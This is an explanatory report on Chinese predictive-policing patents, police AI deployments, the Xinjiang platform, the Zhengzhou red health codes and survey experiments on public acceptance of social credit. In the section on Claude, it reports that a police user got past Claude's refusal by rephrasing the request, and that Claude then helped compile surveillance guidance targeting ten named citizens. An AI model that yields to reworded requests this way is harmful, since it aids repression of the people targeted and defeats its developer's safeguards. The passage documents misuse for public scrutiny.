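The most ambitious predictions appear in patents. Inventors have official encouragement, since the State Council's 2025 AI plan promotes early warning for public security. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, found proposals from universities, companies and a police academy:

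| Proposer | Information the system would use | What it would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian Police Academy | Sound sensors, cameras, official reports | Crowds that may become protests or riots |
| Guizhou Normal University | Criminal, drug and psychiatric records, family tensions, emotional states | "Social governance incidents" |
| Southwestern University of Political Science and Law, Chongqing | Noise sensors, facial recognition, social media, work and housing | Petitioners who may be dangerous |
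| Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom | Mobile phone locations | Residents' future behaviour and social risks |
| Henan Songshan Laboratory | Social media, government records, video | Activity among "focus groups" such as migrant workers and parolees |

Sichuan University, where Lin studies, also filed a patent in March 2025 for a system that would combine video, social media and sensor data to warn neighbourhood staff of incidents.

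The Fujian design focuses on places more than people. It would raise an alarm when a crowd starts to form, and would use machine learning to improve from recordings of incidents it missed. It would forecast only minutes ahead and would not need a file on anyone in the crowd. A false alarm might send two officers to a busy market unnecessarily.

The Chongqing design focuses on individual petitioners, who often pursue a grievance for years without success. Sensors in the rooms where they meet officials would detect raised voices and scan faces for strong emotion. The system would also treat a petitioner as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for over a year, were homeless or stayed indoors for a week.

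These are fixed thresholds, much like the points rules in Meritown, and a clerk could apply them by hand. They also penalise people for the problems that led them to petition. A man who lost his job in the dispute he is complaining about would count as more dangerous because he is unemployed. Someone also has to notice that he hasn't left his flat, probably a grid worker, one of the community staff who each watch over a small area and upload reports through an app.

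Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" of its system. A general language model can produce a plausible judgement about anyone, even if it was never trained on data about people who went on to cause an incident. Nobody would know how often its forecasts were right without comparing them with what happened later. The China Media Project also points out that the patent does not explain how the system would distinguish a minor criminal record from a serious one, or account for family tension caused by living with an abusive parent.

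A university can file a patent without having a customer or any data, and the China Media Project leaves open whether police will ever use these systems. The patents are therefore better evidence of what inventors think officials want than of which systems officials have.

### What governments have bought

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines a 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, for a platform to analyse about 2,300 video sources. The technology company Baidu won the contract. Most of the tasks concerned street order, such as spotting badly parked cars and unlicensed vendors. The platform also had to watch for gatherings and raise alarms, but the tender did not specify which gatherings should trigger one.

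Alarms from Zhangjiang can reach Pudong's "City Brain", a control centre that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to breaches of waste rules. By 2019 the City Brain was sharing more than 8,000 video channels with the police. The district had built a single system for both rubbish collection and public security, so nobody had to divert the data secretly.

In early 2025 many local police forces in China announced that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their systems, often mentioning risk evaluation and prediction. The police in Weiyuan, a county in the western province of Gansu, gave more detail than most, describing a platform that analyses suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help decide where to send officers. These announcements are better evidence than a patent, because the forces had at least connected the software, but they do not show that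 its forecasts are accurate. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the abilities they advertise may be little more than marketing.

At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, companies offered to assess suspects' mental state and risk level, according to Albee Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026). Tiandy, a surveillance equipment maker, showed a camera that estimates heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen for up to six people after about ten seconds. The company said the results were over 90 per cent accurate.

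Even if that figure is correct, it applies only to measuring the body. An innocent man waiting for interrogation may have a faster pulse than a practised thief. To infer a risk level from a pulse, the police would need evidence that the two are related, which a trade fair demonstration does not provide. Tiandy also offered a more convincing use for the equipment, which could warn of a medical emergency or alert supervisors when an officer breaks the rules by conducting an interrogation alone.

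### Systems in use

Much of the documented police use of AI is for recognising people. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2022 the police traced people who had protested against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home. In both cases the police were looking for people for something they had already done, so no forecast was involved.

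Prediction is routine in fraud prevention. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article from the state magazine Beijing Review, describes models that look for patterns such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts. When a model finds one, it can alert the local police, who try to reach the potential victim before any money is sent. Because the model flags the potential victim, a mistaken flag leads only to an unnecessary phone call, but the models still need data on who is calling whom.

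The magazine calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and mentions a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. It does not compare places with and without the technology, so the fall could have many other causes.

Shanghai's police used to describe a "Public Security Brain" with more than 700,000 "neurons". The system was supposed to shift their work from responding to emergencies towards managing risks. The neurons were sensors, including smoke detectors and electronic gates in housing estates. Smoke detectors give early warning of fires but don't predict how residents will behave.

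Shanghai's prosecutors provide a stronger example. Their 206 System, developed by the company iFlyTek, has been running since 2019. Among other things, it assesses how dangerous a suspect would be to society, and prosecutors and judges can use the result when deciding whether to arrest someone or suspend a sentence. Two academics who got inside access to the system, with data from 2018 to 2021, found that it weighed more than 50 variables. These covered both the case, such as the seriousness of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had confessed, and the suspect's circumstances, including occupation, assets and credit history.

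This forecast about an individual can help decide whether that person is detained. Even the EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles alone might not cover it, because the person already faces a specific accusation. The defence learns the system's recommendation but not its data, algorithm or accuracy. A lawyer can therefore argue that a client is harmless but cannot show, for example, that the system overstates the danger from people without steady work.

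Under another Shanghai case-handling tool, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model flags for prosecution has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. Requiring reasons is a sensible check on favouritism, but it also gives busy prosecutors an incentive to agree with the model, since agreeing takes no extra work. Trials are also unlikely to expose mistakes, because Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

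Prisons have adopted similar tools. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou used facial recognition at roll call to flag prisoners who appeared angry, so that a psychologist could step in. An angry face is weak evidence of what someone will do, and a prisoner can avoid being flagged by learning to keep his face blank. The prison authorities in Fujian said in March 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to build models that predict trends from prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments.

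Ryan and colleagues also found that AI now does much of the online censorship, although companies still employ people to catch satire and coded language. This software assesses posts rather than their authors, but a record of whose posts a platform had deleted would give the Chongqing system the data it needs to count a petitioner's inflammatory comments.

### Police work done with Claude

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, an American AI company that could see what users asked its Claude models to do. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly review by the campaign group Human Rights in China, mainly highlighted the company's findings about religious leaders and communities abroad. The findings about people inside China are closest to Lin's subject.

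According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion. The unit collected material automatically, queried a government surveillance database and sent its supervisors daily reports on sensitive incidents. Anthropic linked this work to a user at a police academy, who obtained guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". Some were to be stopped from petitioning, some summoned for coercive talks and others closely watched.

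Claude had refused an earlier request to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user rephrased the request and got what they wanted. In another case, a state security bureau used the model for many sessions without being stopped and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same.

Stopping someone from petitioning requires guessing that he is about to petition, so this was prediction with consequences for named people. It was also crude, because the user had no trained risk model or tested error rate and used a single prompt to have a language model sort people into categories. Work like this doesn't require a city-wide score or a contract with Baidu.

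Anthropic does not report whether officers approached any of the ten people. It says it believes the accounts belonged to a police unit, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check. In a separate case of opinion monitoring, it had only medium confidence that a contractor was working for government clients. But Anthropic saw the requests and the answers, so its account is better evidence of use than a supplier's brochure. OpenAI similarly found, according to Human Rights in China, that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

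AI's effect on staffing may matter more than the quality of its predictions. Anthropic describes a unit collecting intelligence on religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Staff shortages, as in Suzhou's small social credit office, have protected many residents whose files would have drawn attention if anyone had read them, but AI is removing that protection.

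### The Xinjiang platform

The best-documented case of Chinese police acting on such flags predates these language models. In Xinjiang, in China's far west, the authorities built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to gather information about residents and pick out people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that connected officials to the platform and spent about a year reverse engineering it to work out what it was designed to do.

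The app treated much lawful behaviour as suspicious, such as avoiding neighbours or seldom using the front door. It was part of a campaign against the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. According to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible, the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

In *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims*, Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps. The South China Morning Post reported that the system had targeted people for legal activities and characteristics.

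A human did review these cases, so formally the software did not decide alone. But Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform contained errors that wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. Under those orders, human review could do little to correct the errors.

No one could measure the platform's accuracy from the results, because a harmless man who was detained and committed no crime looked like a success for prevention. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression. In her view, better data would not have helped, because the authorities were using the appearance of calculation to justify a policy aimed at a whole people.

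The Xinjiang case may not fully apply to the rest of China, because the platform was a police system separate from social credit and served a campaign more severe than any other province has seen. Still, Ryan and colleagues say that forms of surveillance first developed in Xinjiang spread to regions where most people are Han Chinese.

### Effects on arrests and protest

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) offers a theory and a statistical test of whether surveillance changes how a government generally treats its people, which case studies can't show. In the theory, a ruler does not know which citizens oppose him. He can try to keep everyone content with schools, roads and clinics, but this is expensive because most of the money goes to people who would never have rebelled.

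An invented example shows why Xu expects better surveillance to bring more repression of selected people and less spending on everyone. In a county of a million residents, 500 might organise a revolt. Spending 100 yuan on each resident would cost 100 million yuan. If surveillance identified the 500, the county could instead spend 20,000 yuan on watching or arresting each of them, for a total of 10 million. Xu's expectation conflicts with Lin's hope that better information will lead governments to spend public money where it does the most good.

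To test the theory, Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time instead of levels. If political arrests rose from four to seven in a county that installed a system, and from four to five in a similar county that did not, the estimated effect would be two arrests, because one of the three extra arrests would probably have happened anyway. Xu found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and local spending on public security, and reduced the provision of public goods.

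The method works only if both groups of counties would have changed in the same way without the surveillance. That assumption is hard to rely on here, because local governments tend to spend more on digital surveillance after many protests, especially violent ones. A county that buys a system because it expects trouble might have arrested more activists even without it. Xu's study also covers digital surveillance in general, so it does not isolate the effect of AI or of forecasts.

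In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on unrest across China since the early 2010s. They found that unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, including some for commercial customers. Facial recognition can deter people from protesting because they fear that the police will identify them afterwards, so the result does not show that police can predict who will protest.

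Others doubt that they ever will. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run. But it argues that large-scale prediction forces rulers to choose between a low threshold for suspicion, which creates new grievances among harmless people, and a high one, which misses real opponents. The article predicts that governments will swing between the two, and gives China as an example. It also warns of a "panopticon bluff". If people believe that the state sees everything, they will censor themselves whether or not the software works, so police can benefit when their suppliers exaggerate what it can do.

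An essay published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, objects that although AI can replace many police officers, people remain inventive and hard to predict, especially when an official blunder suddenly causes hardship. A model trained on last year's protests has no data on blunders made since. Suzhou residents objected to the city's civility code within days of its introduction, so a forecast based on their past conduct would have had little relevant data.

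### Whether police forecasts and social credit are connected

None of these patents, purchases or studies shows the police using forecasts to calculate social credit scores, or using residents' scores to make forecasts. The closest example is the use of credit history in Shanghai's 206 System. "Credit history" may simply mean a record of loans and repayments, and Ryan and colleagues do not connect it with the social credit system or with a city score. Even so, prosecutors deciding whether to detain someone who has not yet been convicted can apparently consider information meant to help banks judge borrowers, which is a form of function creep.

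The other known contacts, the police monitoring of Meritown's lowest-graded residents and the convictions in Jiangsu's credit files, involve no prediction.

There are good reasons for police prediction and the social credit system to stay separate. The police already have cameras, phone records and their own files, and a score based on volunteering and sorting rubbish would add little. The social credit system, in turn, is not supposed to use police predictions, since the State Council's guidance already rules out treating someone as dishonest because of a forecast.

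This separation means that the police can build the behavioural prediction Lin fears without using social ratings. Abolishing a city's score or limiting only social credit data would not affect the crowd alarms in Zhangjiang, for example.

Social credit and predictive policing are most likely to be combined through shared city platforms, which bring together records that government offices used to keep separately. In September 2026 Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that will analyse data from across the government to improve services and emergency response. A senior official said the system was not meant for watching individuals. But Human Rights in China points out that the plan includes an incident platform led by the police, and wants clear limits on who may see the data and how long the government may keep them.

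## The Henan health codes, a case of restriction without an offence

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of the central province of Henan, used a shared government database to keep people away from a protest. They turned the pandemic health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which marked them as possible Covid carriers. The officials had no medical reason to do this and did not accuse the customers of any offence.

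### How the health code worked

Chinese cities began introducing health codes in February 2020, and almost all had one by the end of March. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, a study of contact tracing in China, describes many separate city systems that existed alongside provincial and national ones. Users registered with their real names and identity numbers, usually through WeChat or the payment app Alipay.

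National standards called for four kinds of data: personal details, the day's temperature and symptoms, places visited, and medical information such as test results. Software applied local rules to these data and gave each person a colour. Zhong (2022) explains in *China's COVID Apps* that green generally meant healthy and yellow meant possible exposure. Red was for people with Covid and their close contacts.

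People also had to scan a "venue code" at the entrance to stations, shops and other public places. Their phone then showed their colour for staff to check. Someone with a red code had to quarantine and could not enter public places or use public transport.

The system therefore restricted innocent people by design. A woman who had sat beside an infected passenger had done nothing wrong, but she might infect others. If her code turned red, she could appeal through neighbourhood workers. According to the South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that's become part of life in China*, she would usually have to take a test, say where she had been in the past fortnight or finish a period of isolation at home. These steps make sense when a code is red for medical reasons, but a negative test does not help someone whose code is red for another reason.

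### From frozen savings to red codes

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut their online banking systems, supposedly for an upgrade, and later refused withdrawals at the counter too. They and banks in neighbouring Anhui cut customers off from tens of billions of yuan, according to Caixin's *Politburo Vows to Resolve Village Bank Risks* (2022). Many of the customers lived in other provinces. In late May, hundreds of people protested outside the Henan office of the banking regulator.

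Many depositors planned to gather in Zhengzhou on 13 June. Some left home with green codes that turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station, although official data showed no risk areas in Henan. In *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022), two of them said they ended up in a local school, where police told them to go home.

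Other depositors tested the system remotely. A venue code is an image, so someone in Zhengzhou could send one to a depositor in another province to scan. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a depositor in Qingdao whose Zhengzhou code turned red in this way on 11 June. A week later her Qingdao code also turned red, though she had not left home. Four relatives on another depositor's household registration also received red codes.

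Local offices gave conflicting explanations. An employee on the city's hotline blamed a database error. A district office said that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance had received red codes, as Sixth Tone reported in *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022). The district's explanation could not explain why people who had never set out also received red codes.

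The criticism spread well beyond the depositors. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote that using health codes for other purposes broke the Covid rules and would reduce public support for the system.

### The official inquiry

Zhengzhou's discipline authorities opened an inquiry on 17 June and published the result five days later. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the fullest account in English. Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision, and three other people carried it out.

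| Person | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance in the city's epidemic command centre, and a senior official of the party's political and legal commission | Dismissal from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Zhao Yong and Chen Chong | Officials responsible for social stability and health codes | Demerit for Zhao, serious demerit for Chen |
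| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of the city's big data company | Demerit |

Some news reports refer to five officials, but Yang was a company executive, as Caixin noted in *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022).

Of the 1,317 people, 446 had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou. The other 871, about two thirds, had scanned one from elsewhere. The total covers customers of the banks, so it may leave out relatives such as the four in the depositor's household. It also comes from the city whose officials committed the abuse, and no outside body appears to have checked it.

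All the penalties were disciplinary. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on further investigation by the police or supervisory authorities. The inquiry did not explain how the officials had obtained the customers' details. The officials could not have identified depositors from health data alone, so somebody must have given them information that customers had provided to a bank.

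### Anger on Weibo

Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024), two public policy researchers in Shanghai, studied the public reaction in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究*. They collected 33,890 posts about health codes published on the social media platform Weibo in 2021 and 2022, and selected 6,108 closely related to the Henan case. Adding 3,220 comments on those posts brought the total to 9,328 texts.

Software rated how positive or negative each text was. Liang and Liu then gave more weight to texts that other users had endorsed. In their formula, the score of a post is

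θ₁ × *s* × ln(*L* + *R*) + θ₂ × *C*,

where *s* is the post's sentiment, *L* its likes and *R* its reposts. *C* is the total for the comments, each weighted by its own likes, and θ₁ and θ₂ set the balance between post and comments. Leaving out the comments and θ₁, a post with a sentiment of −1 and 100 likes and reposts would score about −4.6. With 10,000 it would score −9.2. A post with a single like and no reposts would score zero, however angry it was, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The results therefore show which feelings attracted support more than how the average user felt.

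Discussion came in two waves. The first began on 13 June, reached about 900 posts in a day and produced the most negative scores of the period. The second began on 8 July, when depositors in provinces such as Shandong and Liaoning reported that their codes had turned red again. It drew almost as many posts, but the scores fell much less.

Liang and Liu attribute the difference to a faster and more effective official response. In July, Zhengzhou's big data bureau responded the same day, blaming a fault during a system upgrade and saying it had fixed the problem by eight in the evening. Three days later, the province announced it would start advancing depositors their money. The promise of repayment could have calmed people even if the bureau had said nothing, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

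The most negative scores came from opinion leaders, which the researchers define as active personal accounts with more than 10,000 followers. This is partly because the formula takes into account likes and reposts, and such accounts attract more of them. Experts and news organisations had positive scores, which Liang and Liu interpret as support for health codes in general and a belief that the people running them were at fault. But the expert group contributed only 49 posts.

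Feelings were negative in nearly every province. The lowest scores came from Zhejiang and Liaoning, not Henan, a pattern the researchers link to where the affected depositors lived. They also say attention was highly concentrated in certain regions, but their measure of clustering is only 0.031 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no pattern.

Censorship also complicates any study of Weibo. In the summer of 2022, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a plan to link health codes to public transport in Beijing. Her post disappeared in less than 24 hours, according to Zhong. If moderators removed the angriest posts about Henan, the scores understate how negative the reaction was, and the second wave could seem calmer partly because moderators deleted more posts.

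Liang and Liu make three recommendations. Governments should define how much power algorithms have in official decisions, because the old limits no longer apply and neither law nor custom has set new ones. They should also tell the public promptly and truthfully when something goes wrong. The third recommendation concerns moral hazard, which arises because a government depends on officials and programmers who understand a system better than it does and can misuse it without their superiors noticing.

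This last idea only partly fits Zhengzhou. Feng ran a department of the command centre and was not a programmer hiding something from his superiors. The people who managed the codes did what he asked, so teaching officials more about the software would not have stopped him. It might have helped to require anyone changing a code to record a medical reason in a log kept outside the city's control.

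### A human forecast, outside social credit

Officials chose the depositors and had their codes changed; no algorithm had flagged them as dangerous. If the software had only applied the health rules, most of them would presumably have kept their green codes. The case is nevertheless sometimes cited as proof of what Chinese algorithms do to people.

The officials still made a kind of forecast. They restricted bank customers because they expected them to protest, based only on the fact that each had money in one of the banks. Some may just have wanted to make a withdrawal.

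The health code was not part of the social credit system either. It used different data under different rules, and a red code did not put anyone on a blacklist, although Suzhou had briefly placed its civility code in the same app as its health code. Unlike the builder in the earlier example, who is on the court blacklist and cannot buy a train ticket because a court found that he owes money and can pay, the depositors could not travel freely because banks owed them money.

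The case does support the last step of Lin's argument, from a rating to a decision. Once every station and shop checks the same status, whoever controls that status can restrict a person at all of them, and the guard at the door doesn't need to know why. It is also a clear example of function creep. A model that predicted protests could feed its results into such a system without any change to the checks at the door, but the Zhengzhou restrictions needed only a list of names.

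The abuse was already against the rules. In early 2020, China's internet regulators said that data collected for the pandemic should not be used for other purposes, and the inquiry found that the five had broken Henan's own regulations on health codes. These rules gave investigators grounds to punish the five afterwards, but did not stop anyone from changing the codes.

### Whether the checks worked

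A defender of the system can point out that the authorities acted quickly. The penalties came nine days after the first wave of complaints, and the man most responsible lost his posts. Two days later, Lei Zhenglong of the National Health Commission said that health codes were only for controlling the epidemic, according to *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (Zhang Zhihao, 2022). The penalties gave officials elsewhere a reason to be careful.

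The depositor with four affected relatives said the family's codes turned green on 14 June, after heavy media coverage that day but before any investigation had begun. Nothing in the published account suggests that a supervisor, an auditor or the software had raised an alarm.

The depositors also had an unusual advantage, because hundreds of them had the same problem with the same banks and could compare their codes to see the pattern. Even so, according to Liang and Liu, many at first assumed they had crossed paths with an infected person. A human rights lawyer had earlier accused the authorities of changing his code to stop him from travelling. He had no such group to support him, and his complaint led to no known penalties.

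The codes turned red again on 8 July, which makes it harder to say that the penalties solved the problem. The explanation that a faulty upgrade was to blame may be true, but in June the hotline had blamed a database error when officials had in fact ordered the change. On 10 July, a large crowd of depositors protested in Zhengzhou, and security men broke up the protest by force.

A predictive model could make this kind of exposure less likely. If it picked out 1,317 people across a city for many different reasons, they might not share a bank or have any cause to contact one another.

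### The codes and their data after 2022

China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. The national travel-tracking app, which was separate from the local health codes, went offline on 13 December, as The China Project reported in *The end of China's national COVID-tracking app* (2022). The phone companies behind it erased its data.

The law also required local governments to delete the data from their codes, since organisations must delete personal information once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Some governments complied. Guangdong said in February 2023 that it had deleted the Covid data from its app. Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, deleted a billion pieces of data and closed 40 apps in March, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*.

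Others kept the codes for new uses. The South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* reports that Beijing and Guizhou merged theirs into general platforms for government services. Shanghai's data centre said its code had never been only for the pandemic. A person close to one provincial capital's data system told the newspaper that its pandemic data would probably go into a police database. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said the legal duty to delete the data was clear but its enforcement "lacks real teeth".

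In August 2023, the health code apps of all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China were still accessible. Jiang and Zheng (2023), in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*, compared 30 of their privacy policies with the law and related standards. The policies met 59.9 per cent of the requirements on average. Twenty-two included a promise to delete or anonymise data when the retention period ended, but only two included a promise to tell third parties to do the same. Deleting the original data would not remove a copy already held by the police or a contractor. Jiang and Zheng assessed what the policies promised, so a good score does not prove that an agency deleted anything. Apps that still opened may also no longer have held Covid data.

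The health code also became a model for later projects. Jiang and Zheng describe a plan to give every citizen a multifunctional health code by 2025, for use in medical care and disease prevention. Asia Times, a Hong Kong news site, describes a plan for "one code for all" that would link people's identity numbers to their health information. With a single code, patients would not have to carry several cards or repeat their medical history at each hospital. The red codes in Zhengzhou were effective because many institutions checked them, and a single code would give officials another status of that kind.

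## Surveys and experiments on what Chinese citizens accept

Public anger made Suzhou withdraw its civility code and drew attention to the red codes in Zhengzhou. Such anger could restrain the shift to surveillance that Lin warns of only if many people objected to having their behavior scored and predicted, and the early evidence suggested that few did.

Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 people between February and April 2018 and published the results in 2019. Her sample matched China's internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. In MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, she reports that 80 per cent somewhat or strongly approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent neither approved nor disapproved, and 1 per cent disapproved.

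Respondents may not have had city scores in mind. Kostka asked about social credit systems in general, and more than 80 per cent of the sample used a commercial one, most often Sesame Credit. Only 7 per cent knew that they were in a local government scheme, rising to 11 per cent among people living somewhere that had one. Someone who likes hiring a bicycle without a deposit could approve of "social credit" without having thought about what their city might do with their file.

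Approval was highest among older people and among richer, better-educated and urban people, who Kostka thinks benefit more. Chuncheng Liu, one of the researchers who studied Meritown, also found more support among advantaged people. However, according to SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, Communist Party members were less likely to support social credit, perhaps because they face extra scrutiny without enough power to avoid it.

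Most of Kostka's respondents also wanted a more centralised system than the one they had. In her Good Authority article *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019), she reports that 59 per cent wanted the central government to run a national scheme, while 9 per cent preferred local governments. Those who wanted a national scheme apparently did not value the fragmentation that partly protects them.

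No survey from 2024 or later appears to have repeated Kostka's question. Most newer studies are experiments, and they suggest that the approval she found depends on what people know.

### How information changes the answers

In *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) asked 215 students at three mainland universities about four specific policies. Approval ranged from 41 to 57 per cent, well below Kostka's figure. The most popular policy, which already involved AI, would use cameras to recognise people who broke traffic rules and fine them immediately.

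Another policy was an overall score, based on behaviour ranging from paying bills to sorting rubbish, that would decide such things as who could book a high-speed train. At first, 53 per cent of the Chinese students approved of it. After they read about its possible benefits and dangers, approval fell to 29 per cent. German students became slightly more favourable after reading the same material and Taiwanese students did not change, so the material was probably not simply biased against the score. But every student read it, so there was no comparison group, and some may have changed their answer because they thought being asked again meant they should.

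Ordinary surveys have a related problem. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, found in a nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users that people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. The survey answers can't show whether state media persuaded them or whether people who already liked the government's projects chose to follow state media.

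An experiment can separate the two explanations. If researchers randomly assign a few hundred people to read one of two texts, the groups will be roughly alike in income, politics and news habits, as well as in anything the researchers did not think to ask about. A difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must then come from the texts.

Xu, Kostka and Cao did this in 2019 with 750 students at three elite universities in the east, north and west of China. They divided the students at random into four groups:

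- A control group received neither kind of information.
- One group read about social credit keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident.
- One group read about political repression, for example the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government.
- One group read about both.

In SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12 per cent, to roughly 6.6, while reading about public order did not raise it. The fall was larger among students who got their news only from state media, perhaps because the information was newer to them. The researchers also reviewed 646 state media reports on social credit. Only 2.8 per cent were negative, and a single sentence in one of them touched on political repression.

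So information affects opinion, but a score of 6.6 still indicates support. The students also gave their opinions just after reading a short text, and nobody knows how many still held them a month later.

Later experiments tested which features of a system people mind. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, showed 1,600 people in China either Western or Chinese descriptions of the social credit system. The critical Western description reduced support among people who had read that the system monitors social behaviour, but not among those who had read that it monitors financial behaviour. This suggests that people, like Lin, distinguish between a list of debtors and a record of citizens' conduct.

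Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online experiments in March and April 2023, each with more than 1,000 people, mostly under 40. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, to repress particular dissidents, or both. Respondents then rated cameras in public places, cameras in housing estates, phone location tracking and monitoring of phone activity.

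Most respondents accepted both kinds of camera, but support for phone surveillance was much lower. Learning why the state wanted the information reduced support for all four measures, especially the most intrusive. However, police officers in a southern city had told Chen and Zhan in 2022 that they preferred phone location data to other surveillance tools because it was convenient and accurate.

In a later and much larger experiment, reported in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka (2025) gave 4,507 people information about eight forms of digital control. They also interviewed 50 other people. People who learned how the controls worked became only slightly more angry or afraid, but they felt much less positive, and their support for the government's digital policies fell significantly. Learning about surveillance had a stronger effect than learning about censorship, and the effects were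 greatest when people thought the measures were aimed at them personally.

A forecast about a named resident is a highly personal form of surveillance, so these results suggest that people would dislike such forecasts if they knew about them. But none of these experiments asked about forecasts or measured whether anyone complained, opted out or protested.

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Authoritarian Cue Effect of State Repression*, argue that knowledge of repression can also lead citizens to support more of it, because they may take the state's punishment of a behaviour as a sign that it was wrong. The two effects are compatible. Students may already have a view on whether criticising the government deserves punishment, whereas people who hear that a stranger is "high risk" have little to go on except the label.

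### Human officials and AI

Two studies in the same 2025 issue of the *Journal of Public Administration*, published in Guangzhou, deal with AI directly. For *Do Citizens Trust “Humans” or “Artificial Intelligence” More in the Public Sector?*, He Siqi and Liu Bingsheng recruited 1,040 people online and asked each to imagine one of eight short scenes. In each scene, a human or an AI at a public hospital or a tax office either answered a general question or made a decision. Respondents then rated their trust from 1 to 10.

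Respondents trusted the AI less than the human, by 0.65 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.49 to 0.82), although He and Liu had expected the opposite. The gap was moderate, at roughly half a standard deviation. They trusted the human more in both hospital scenes and when asking for tax advice. The difference was not significant in the tax inspection, in which the inspector obtained a person's income records, analysed them and decided whether the person had broken the law.

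The tax inspection is the scenario closest to Lin's subject, and respondents were as willing to be judged by an AI as by an official. They may have thought that an AI inspector would be impartial. But the scenario involved past income rather than a forecast, and the AI had the same evidence as the human.

People who often used AI trusted the AI scenes about 0.85 points more than other respondents, but their trust in humans was no different. He and Liu did not randomly assign how often people used AI, so people who trust AI may use it more. If using AI builds trust, public wariness will weaken as more people use it daily.

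In the other study, Wang Ge, Xiang Li and Zhang Zhejun ran a conjoint experiment with 1,356 people. Respondents compared invented public health services that used algorithms. The services' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Disclosing the use of an algorithm put people off more when the agency used it at a more important stage of the decision. Information about how well the algorithm performed, how involved it was and who was responsible for it could make a service more or less appealing.

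This complicates Lin's call for transparent procedures. An agency may lose support if it admits using an algorithm for its most important decisions, so it has a reason to be vague about how it makes them. But disclosure still serves the public, because it lets people withhold support from a system they dislike.

People may also object less to a machine watching them than to one treating them. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people in a field experiment with students in two regions of China. He argues that digital surveillance offends people less because no human intrudes on their private lives. Replacing Rongcheng's village record-keepers with software might therefore make a scoring scheme more acceptable while allowing it to collect more information.

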